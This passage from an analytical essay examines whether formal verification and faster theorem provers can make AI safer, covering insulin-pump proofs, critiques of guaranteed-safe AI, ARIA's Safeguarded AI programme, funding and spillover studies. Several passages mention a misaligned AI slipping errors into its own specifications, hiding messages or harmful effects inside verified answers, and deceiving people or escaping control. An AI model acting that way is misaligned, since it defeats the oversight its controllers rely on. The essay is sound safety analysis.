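A strong prover could do the proof and the calculation, and perhaps help with the design. Everything else in the table depends on facts about people and devices, including the weakest part of the argument, the error bounds. Singh and colleagues set these at three standard deviations, as calculated by a filter that uses average values for the patient. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about one estimate in 370 would fall outside the bounds, so the theorem's "at every time" depends on an assumption that is only usually true. The equations also have no term for exercise or fever, so the assumed ranges would have to cover their effects. Singh and colleagues also tested the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 quantities, but those tests cover only the cases they ran.

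Other researchers have asked for a probability of safety instead of certainty. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) uses a patient model with nine quantities and requires a 95 per cent chance of staying safe. No controller reached that threshold. For the best one, the 99 per cent confidence interval for that chance ran from 94.2 to 99.2 per cent. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison with the work of Singh and colleagues, but a more detailed model generally represents the patient more accurately and is harder to prove things about.

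### Objections to the world model and the word "harm"

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about physical machines. Engineers formally verified software aboard the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. The proofs ruled out certain software faults, but not a short circuit or a bad landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

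Dickson's main example is a system, proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, that would bound the risk of harm from any DNA sequence a customer orders. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google years, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

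Other threats are hard even to define. An authentic photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so a specification against misinformation cannot simply forbid false statements. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimizes for it. Some of their example specifications are much closer to theorems than others. Their specification for translating code from C to Rust is that both programs behave the same way, which is nearly a theorem already. Their specification for household robots includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans, a requirement still stated in plain English.

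Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, raises a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even with a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches the world accurately enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time listing the threats and asking directly why each would or would not occur. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof may lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. That seems unlikely to matter for an insulin pump, where the uncertainty is about the patient.

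Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Its chips could differ from the design or contain a back door. An online AI service is even harder to check, because the user cannot inspect it at all.

### Looser models, backup controllers and narrow domains

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that a model can be correct without being exact. If a model correctly states that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof can rely on that limit even if the exact temperature is unknown. The ranges in the insulin theorem work the same way. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, adds that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero, since a specification can itself contain a probability. This is a fair account of Dalrymple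 and colleagues' position. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write of guarantees and of actions that are physically impossible.

Ammann also proposes checking the model while the system runs. An advanced controller operates the system, and a simpler backup takes over if measurements depart from the model's predictions. The verifier then only has to show, a step or two ahead, that the backup could still return the system to safety. In the insulin example, the backup could stop the pump, but it would have to do so while the amount of active insulin was still low enough for the patient to recover, so this backup depends on a patient model too.

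For viruses, Ammann suggests a narrower question than Dickson's, whether the virus can enter human cells. The model could then cover only how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect anyone. A rule against entry would also block some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts. This is a much smaller task than simulating a body, but it leaves out one of the dangers on Dickson's list, the insertion of a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. The model would also have to be reliable enough to rule out entry, and Ammann concedes that all this is beyond current capabilities.

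Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication to tie a certificate to the particular machine on the bench, and using hardware that resists tampering. A dangerous AI might also hide a message or a harmful effect inside an answer that passes verification. Ammann would therefore have the AI prove that its answer is the only correct one, so that it could only give the answer or withhold it.

Proponents make their largest concession about human behaviour. Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and understandable would itself be an AGI. They propose instead to allow a set of possible behaviours and require the system to be safe for every one of them, which works only if the set is limited. If the insulin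 theorem allowed meals of any size, no pump could meet its conditions. Likewise, a model of a person that allows every possible reaction to a sentence allows harmful ones, so hardly any sentence will pass. A reader commenting on Ammann's post asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology, and the proposals above do not provide one.

### ARIA's changes of plan

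The largest attempt to carry out these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing world models, specifications and certificates; AI systems specially trained to use those tools; and applications to physical systems. Dalrymple hoped to show that powerful AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that let through only verified outputs, and so build agreement that it should be used only in this way. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported nine research teams on the applications.

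In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan for a specially trained AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought a dedicated team was now worth much less, because many of the abilities it would develop would arrive "soon by default". ARIA put the £18 million meant for that work into the tools.

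ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that fast progress had disproved the programme's assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and focuses first on cybersecurity. Eight projects sharing £22 million are testing whether AI can help prove properties of software and hardware in real use.

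So the programme has moved from the physical world towards objects that are already formal, or nearly so. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and the existing physical projects are continuing to their planned end. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, covers supply chains for medicines. HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of these supply chains, and is now building and testing systems with industrial partners.

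### Proofs about neural networks

Another approach is to prove a property of the AI system's own network. The usual property is local robustness, which means that no change smaller than a stated amount to one given input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, alters the network's answer. A verifier can prove this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a unit computes 2x − y, with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. If, after the last layer, the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the property holds. But the ranges tend to widen at each layer, and in a large network they can become too wide to prove anything.

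Local robustness is easy to state because it refers to nothing outside the network. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned online overview, puts the limit for proving it at about a million neurons, and only in specialised cases. Hatfield-Dodds says that language models with a few billion parameters are far beyond the reach of verification tools. Treating a network's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof, but the conclusion would then be irrelevant to the network that actually runs. Local robustness also covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and the network's answer for that input may already be wrong.

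Ammann's 2026 plan relies on a method for networks that control physical equipment. The prover looks for a certificate, such as a function that scores each state of the system, instead of following every calculation. If the score is low at the start, high in every dangerous state, and never rises while the controller is in charge, the system cannot reach a dangerous state. A second neural network can learn the function, and checking it takes much less computation than finding it. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on such certificates among its active theory work. But to show that the score never rises, the checker needs equations for how the system moves, so this method also requires a world model.

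### Does writing the model take general intelligence?

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that at least the prover can be narrow. They describe an agent that interacts only with a proof checker and sees only mathematics and computer science, so it learns little about the outside world. But they suggest starting with a general system at level 3 on Anthropic's scale of AI safety levels. That level covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some low-level autonomy. This system would index the literature, and similarly capable models would translate it into formal statements. The narrow prover would thus depend on strong general models for its training problems, much as AlphaProof did.

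The rest of the work does not always need a general model. For the insulin pump, people had already written the equations and measured typical values, and the requirement fits on two lines. Where scientists understand a process well, a few experts can write the model and a narrow prover can take over. This takes up the experts' time, as HASH's 80 interviews suggest, which limits how many systems they can cover.

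Both proposals would use AI to remove that limit. Ammann wants narrow assistants that know the modelling language very well, suggest additions and find counterexamples, while people still do the writing. She would not fully automate the work, because a misaligned model could slip errors into the description meant to constrain it. Such an assistant probably cannot stay narrow. To point out that the insulin equations leave out exercise, it has to know that exercise changes how the body uses glucose, and to warn about the largest meal, it has to know how people eat. A model trained on medicine might manage this for insulin pumps, but an assistant that helps with grids, medicines and aircraft needs to know about all three.

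Dickson expects AI to give major help with models and specifications only once there is superintelligence, which would be too late. A comment on the same post by Ammann also calls most of the plan, except for securing software, irrelevant by the time AI can carry it out. For software, Dickson's forecast looks too pessimistic, since general models wrote valid specifications for most of the small programs in the CLEVER audit, but that audit did not test models of patients or power grids.

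For a system like the pump, people could do the modelling, so faster provers could improve safety early. But these proposals also respond to the risk of AI deceiving people or escaping their control. A specification that rules this out has to describe people, and writing one seems to need the broad knowledge of a strong general model. Faster provers would then reduce these risks only once such models exist, although a selective strategy was meant to do without them. ARIA's programme already relies on such models, and Ammann lists as an open question whether they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

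## Would speeding up formal proof be a selective way to make AI safer?

People who want to speed up formal proof to make AI safer are applying a general policy that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. He argued that nobody could reliably ban a feasible, commercially valuable technology, but people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, gives his 2019 version of the policy, to slow dangerous technologies and "accelerate the development of beneficial technologies", especially those that reduce threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

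Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this into advice for governments and funders in *Differential technology development*. Their model is climate policy, in which governments have favoured low-emission technologies over others. A technology can reduce the risk from another one by defending against it, making it safer or replacing it. The strategy only works if people can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible and name AI as a promising area for the approach.

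Speeding up formal proof gives defenders more time only if it brings verified software forward by more than it brings forward more dangerous general models. If a programme brings widely used verified software forward by a year and those models forward by a month, defenders gain eleven months. If it brings both forward by a year, they gain no time. If verified software would have arrived just as soon without the programme, the funding has made no difference.

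### What the money pays for

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, is seeking an AI collaborator that would speed up mathematics by orders of magnitude, according to the call for proposals for its three-year expMath programme, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025). Some teams build systems that split a theorem into useful lemmas and translate between English and a language such as Lean. Others test those systems, for example by removing a lemma from a research paper and requiring the system to propose it, formalize it, prove it and explain the proof in English. The target is to succeed on 90 per cent of the test problems in a hundredth of the time a graduate student would need. HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* records one of the programme's contracts, worth up to $5 million to the University of California, Los Angeles, from March 2026.

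DARPA's expMath programme speeds up translation and the choice of lemmas, the parts of formal proof that have depended most on general models. When a prospective applicant asked about uses in science, engineering and software, DARPA (2025) replied that the programme "focuses on pure math".

The AI for Math Fund supports a wider range of work. Renaissance Philanthropy, the non-profit that runs it, announced in March 2026 that the trading firm XTX Markets was adding $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million. The first round supported 29 projects, and new grants range from $100,000 to $1 million. According to Markets Media, the fund pays for software tools, datasets, training for people entering the field, and high-risk ideas. Some grants are for work on provers. For example, UCLA Computer Science reports that Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton are developing search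 algorithms for discovering proofs. Other grants improve the resources available to provers. MIT News describes a project by David Roe and Andrew Sutherland to connect a large database of number theory to Mathlib.

Most of the money for proofs about software goes to using provers rather than building them. ARIA's £59 million programme, which put one of the safety researchers' calls for formal methods into practice, now favours tools and cybersecurity. Anthropic and Theorem used an existing general model to prove that test programs for 123 libraries do not crash.

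| Effort | Money | What it mainly speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| expMath | up to $5 million in one contract | choosing lemmas, translation, tests of provers |
| AI for Math Fund | $31.5 million | tools, datasets, new search methods |
| Gift from XTX's founder, Alex Gerko | $10 million | paid reviewers for Mathlib, a new Lean interface |
| ARIA's money moved from training a prover | £18 million | tools for writing models and specifications |
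| ARIA's cybersecurity projects | £22 million | proofs about software and hardware in use |

Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal to formalize all known mathematics would mostly speed up the library's growth. All these sums are small by industry standards. The start-up Axiom raised more than six times the total of the AI for Math Fund in one funding round.

### Can developers push formal ability alone?

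Lean's kernel can check a prover's proofs even if the prover has never been taught about people, viruses or computer networks. AlphaGeometry was trained only on geometry. Most provers start from a general model, but developers can use an existing one, so paying for more training in Lean need not produce a more capable general model. This is the best argument for treating formal ability as separable from general ability, and an experiment on Goedel-Prover-V2 appears to support it.

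In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that Lean training had made the prover narrower rather than more generally capable. Its base model, Qwen3-32B, scores 89.4 per cent on a standard test of function calling, which means sending correctly formed requests to other programs. After training on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, the prover scored under 5 per cent. When they averaged the weights of the two models, the ability to use tools came back only as proving got worse.

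The lost ability was easy to recover. Chung and colleagues had Qwen3-32B search Mathlib for useful theorems and then write proofs. They discarded the proofs, fewer than 1 per cent of which compiled, and had Goedel-Prover-V2 write new ones from the same search results. After further training on just 100 of these examples, the prover scored 83.8 per cent on the function-calling test, although the examples contained only Lean problems. It also solved 48 of ProofNet's 186 problems instead of 40, because it could now look up theorems it would not have recalled. On miniF2F, where there is less to look up, its score fell by two points.

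Releasing a narrow prover made from a dangerous general model could be risky, since a few examples might restore much of what the training had suppressed. This hardly matters for Qwen3-32B, because anyone can download the original. Developers also have a reason to undo the narrowing, since the prover did better on ProofNet with its general skill restored.

Function calling is only one ability, and it depends heavily on producing an exact format. A model could forget the format and still reason as well as before, or better, and Chung and colleagues did not set out to measure whether this happened.

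### Will general models bring it anyway?

If formal ability comes with general ability, a programme to speed up provers would have little effect, good or bad. ARIA acted on roughly this view when it dropped its plan to train its own prover. expMath may have the same experience. Its call for proposals said that the necessary advances went beyond the statistical approaches of current language models. It suggested testing systems in three subfields, with the Navier–Stokes equations, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP as examples. Within the programme's first year, OpenAI's models produced a proof about Navier–Stokes, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

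On this view, the main drawback of funding specialised provers is that the money may be wasted, because a prover risks being out of date by the time it is finished. The general models that overtook specialised provers are good but limited evidence for this view. They show that a company can combine general and formal abilities in one model, but not that the formal ability developed without dedicated training, because most companies say little about how much Lean they trained their models on.

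*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes how Meituan, a Chinese technology company, added formal proof to a general model with 560 billion parameters. The team trained a small formalizer to translate competition problems into Lean, and removed translations that failed to compile or changed the problem's meaning. A prover then attempted the translated statements in rounds. After each round, the team added the proofs that Lean accepted to the training data and retrained the prover from scratch. A model wrote reasoning to go with each proof, and the team trained the general model on the results alongside ordinary mathematics, code and tool use.

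The team calls formal proof "a capability absent in most LLMs", so in 2025 at least one laboratory thought it had to invest in formal ability separately. If other laboratories did the same, formal ability developed alongside general ability because companies chose to invest in both, and they could have divided their investment differently.

### Szegedy's route from proof to general reasoning

The biggest worry for a selective strategy is that better provers may make general models better. Szegedy argued for something like this in 2019, though he welcomed the prospect. He held that mathematical reasoning applies to anything people can state precisely, including the behaviour of a program and the consequences of a physical model. He thought a system that could learn to reason in almost any area of mathematics would be a convincing demonstration of general intelligence.

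Szegedy did not think formal mathematics alone could produce such a system. People had formalized only a tiny part of mathematics, so there was too little to practise on. A system that explored by itself would need some measure of which theorems are interesting, and nobody knows how to define one. It would also develop an alien mathematics that people could not read, and they would have to formalize every new subject by hand before the system could help them with it. He concluded that the system had to learn from mathematics written in ordinary language, so he wanted it to learn translation and proof together.

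Programming languages are formal, so developers could then fine-tune the system to turn a plain description into a program with a specification and a proof. They could also build its reasoning into other AI systems. If Szegedy was right, speeding up autoformalization would also speed up the technology it was supposed to stay ahead of.

So far, progress has mostly run the other way, with general ability coming first and making formal translation possible. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), by Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues, reported that large language models had opened new prospects for translating informal mathematics into formal language, a goal that had long seemed elusive. AlphaProof, which later used part of Szegedy's design, writes Lean tactics. One danger Szegedy listed was a translator that mastered one subject and never learned to handle another. General models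 avoided this because they were trained on text about every subject before they learned any Lean.

Szegedy's argument is also weaker where it moves from mathematics to everything else. He expected a system that could learn any mathematics to cope with all sciences "once they are formalized precisely". For the insulin pump in the previous section, precise formalization was most of the work. The abstract of the published paper, on Szegedy's page at Google Research, makes a more cautious claim about reasoning in mathematics and computer science.

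A newer version of the argument starts from Lean's use as a source of rewards in training, and doesn't require anyone to formalize the world. The habits that this training rewards, such as justifying each step and splitting a goal into parts, might carry over to work unrelated to formal proof. Some funders would welcome this. Tom Kalil, the head of Renaissance Philanthropy, said when the AI for Math Fund began that it could advance "the reasoning capability of AI systems" as well as mathematics. DARPA's call for proposals lists faster and more effective AI algorithms among the problems that better mathematics might solve. That would be a second kind of feedback, in which the theorems themselves help improve AI.

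### Does practice with formal proof improve anything else?

The most direct evidence of spillover comes from work on checking proofs written in ordinary language. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean to train a model to check such proofs without ever seeing Lean itself. They had Claude models write each step of a proof in both English and Lean, without seeing any error messages. Lean then checked the steps in order. Steps before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failing step and everything after it were labelled "incorrect". A second call to a model separated mathematical errors from mistakes in the Lean code. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human labelling.

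Qwen3-4B, a small general model, was trained to predict the labels from the English alone. For comparison, the same model was trained for the same number of updates on PRM800K, a large collection of solutions in which people had graded each step. The rows of the table use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test of checking mathematics | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels | Four commercial models, no extra training |
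|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (held-out proofs) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |

Lean labels beat human ones on four of the five tests. On ProcessBench they made almost no difference, perhaps partly because that test allows a missing justification if the solution is still valid, whereas Lean does not. The gains are more impressive because the labels are noisy. When Claude Opus 5 judged a sample of supposedly wrong steps without seeing their labels, it rated 13 of 30 as sound in each of the two largest classes of mathematical error.

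So formal checking can improve informal mathematics, at least in a small model. A laboratory could use such a checker to reward a larger model for writing sound proofs in English, and feedback from Lean would then influence general training. People could also use the checker to review arguments that AI systems give them, so this spillover has a safety benefit too. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to extend the method to subjects in which a machine can check only parts of an argument, but they have tested it only in mathematics.

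Another of their comparisons is evidence that skills do not transfer easily. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to solve mathematical problems, rewarding correct final answers, and it got no better at checking proofs. It scored 48.3 on LeanPRM-Bench, and its scores on the other four tests fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. If practice in solving mathematical problems does not make a model better at checking proofs, people should be slow to assume that practice in Lean will improve planning or persuasion.

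*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao et al., 2026) found some transfer between sets of logic puzzles. Its method, PROOF-R1, trains a model on puzzles written in both English and formal logic. The model states which facts each step relies on, and an SMT solver tests whether the step's conclusion follows from them. Later steps can rely only on conclusions that passed. On the hardest puzzles, removing this check lowered one model's accuracy from 44.9 to 37.9 per cent and a stronger model's from 92.6 to 90.3 per cent. Training on one set of puzzles also raised accuracy on two others, from 88.9 to 90.9 per cent and from 80.9 to 94.9 per cent. One of these needed rules of logic that had not appeared in training. But the puzzles supply every premise in formal notation, so they leave out the ambiguity and background knowledge that make ordinary reasoning hard.

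The nearest evidence for coding and other subjects comes from reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics and code, without Lean. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that training on code raised scores by about 9 per cent on code and 15 per cent on mathematics, and that training on mathematics also raised both. Both kinds of training lowered scores on tasks that depend on broad knowledge. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science gained the most from training on other subjects, while logic, simulation and work with tables gained little. The gains were also much smaller on harder tests in mathematics and code.

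In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same mathematical training had opposite effects on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on many tasks outside mathematics, improving one model's performance and worsening the other's. Adding code to the training improved coding but did not help on every task.

Proofs in Lean are both mathematics and code, so training on them is most likely to improve a model in those two subjects. Spillover to coding would worry a safety researcher, because coding skill lets a model attack computer systems or speed up AI research. But none of these three studies trained a model on formal proofs. Meituan's team ran a controlled test in which adding more science and coding problems to a small model's training raised its scores, but their report describes no such test for formal proofs. To settle the question, someone would need to train copies of one general model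 with and without Lean data, using equal compute, and compare them on coding, tool use and science. A large laboratory could do this easily, and may have done so privately.

### One general factor, or many purchases?

If a single underlying ability determines every benchmark score, nobody can raise formal ability much without raising the rest. The research group Epoch AI looked for such an ability in public results from 17 benchmarks. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means no relation. Squaring 0.73 gives about 0.53, so one benchmark's ranking typically accounts for about half the variation in another's. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

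Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* searches a larger collection of scores for the weighted averages of benchmarks that capture the most variation. The best one captures about half and gives similar positive weight to tests of science, coding and mathematics. The second is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they do well at computer tasks and badly at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

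Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the others, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second factor as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models of that period did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

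Neither analysis provides much evidence about formal proof. None of the benchmarks that Epoch AI lists with the most weight is in Lean. The second analysis also leaves out models with fewer than eight benchmark scores, which would rule out almost every specialised prover. Systems like AlphaGeometry and Goedel-Prover-V2 would break the pattern, since they are strong at one thing and useless or untested at the others. The shared factor describes general models that companies have deliberately made good at many things, so it is better evidence about what companies choose to build than about what they could build.

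### Speeding up the uses of provers

The objections above apply mainly to making provers stronger, and much less to funding specifications, reviewers, tools and the installation of verified code. Writing a specification for a decompression library does not make any model more capable, and neither does replacing an old version of that library on a hospital's computers.

These things also don't happen automatically as models improve. Mathlib has thousands of submissions waiting for human review, half the reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were wrong, and a proof about patched code protects only those who install the patch. Companies have more reason to formalize a famous theorem than to work on any of these problems. Renaissance Philanthropy makes a similar judgement when it limits the AI for Math Fund to projects less likely to happen in "a business-as-usual scenario".

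Datasets are probably the least selective of these uses, because the fund wants them larger and more varied for training AI models, and any laboratory can train on what it publishes. Good tests have a similar effect, since every developer could use expMath's missing-lemma problems to find where its models fail. A better-organized Mathlib also helps general models, which search it while they work, but most of the benefit stays within formal proof. Specifications and adoption have the least spillover to general models.

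Funding software verification also brings revenue to general AI companies, because verifying software at scale currently requires paying to use the strongest general models. This revenue is probably a small part of their income and probably has little influence on how fast they move. The larger limitation is that verification addresses only some of the dangers from AI. It can make software harder to break into, including by AI systems, but it does little about an AI that deceives people, since nobody has a formal specification for deception.

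### The same provers help attackers

Trying to prove a program safe also reveals where it is unsafe, because the proof fails at the flaw. Claude found bugs this way during the work on the 123 libraries. An attacker with the same model and the same public code could have found them too. Faster provers therefore help both attackers and defenders, and the result depends on who uses them first and how quickly users install the fixes.

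Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can rewrite a program to make it easier to prove correct, while an attacker has to take it as it is. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a finished proof rules out every flaw of the kind it covers, so a better prover can't help the attacker find more of them. Attackers would then turn to whatever the theorem leaves out, such as the faulty runtime beneath the verified version of zlib. Defenders gain these advantages only once the proof is finished and the verified program is installed. A faster, publicly available prover may make things worse for a while for everyone still running old code, which is another reason to fund adoption before provers.

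Advances in mathematics itself can also help attackers. DARPA's call for proposals lists faster ways to factor large numbers among the hard problems the agency hopes to see solved. Much of the encryption now in use is secure only because factoring is slow. If a fast method were found, any organisation still using that encryption would be exposed, even if its software had been proved to implement it correctly.
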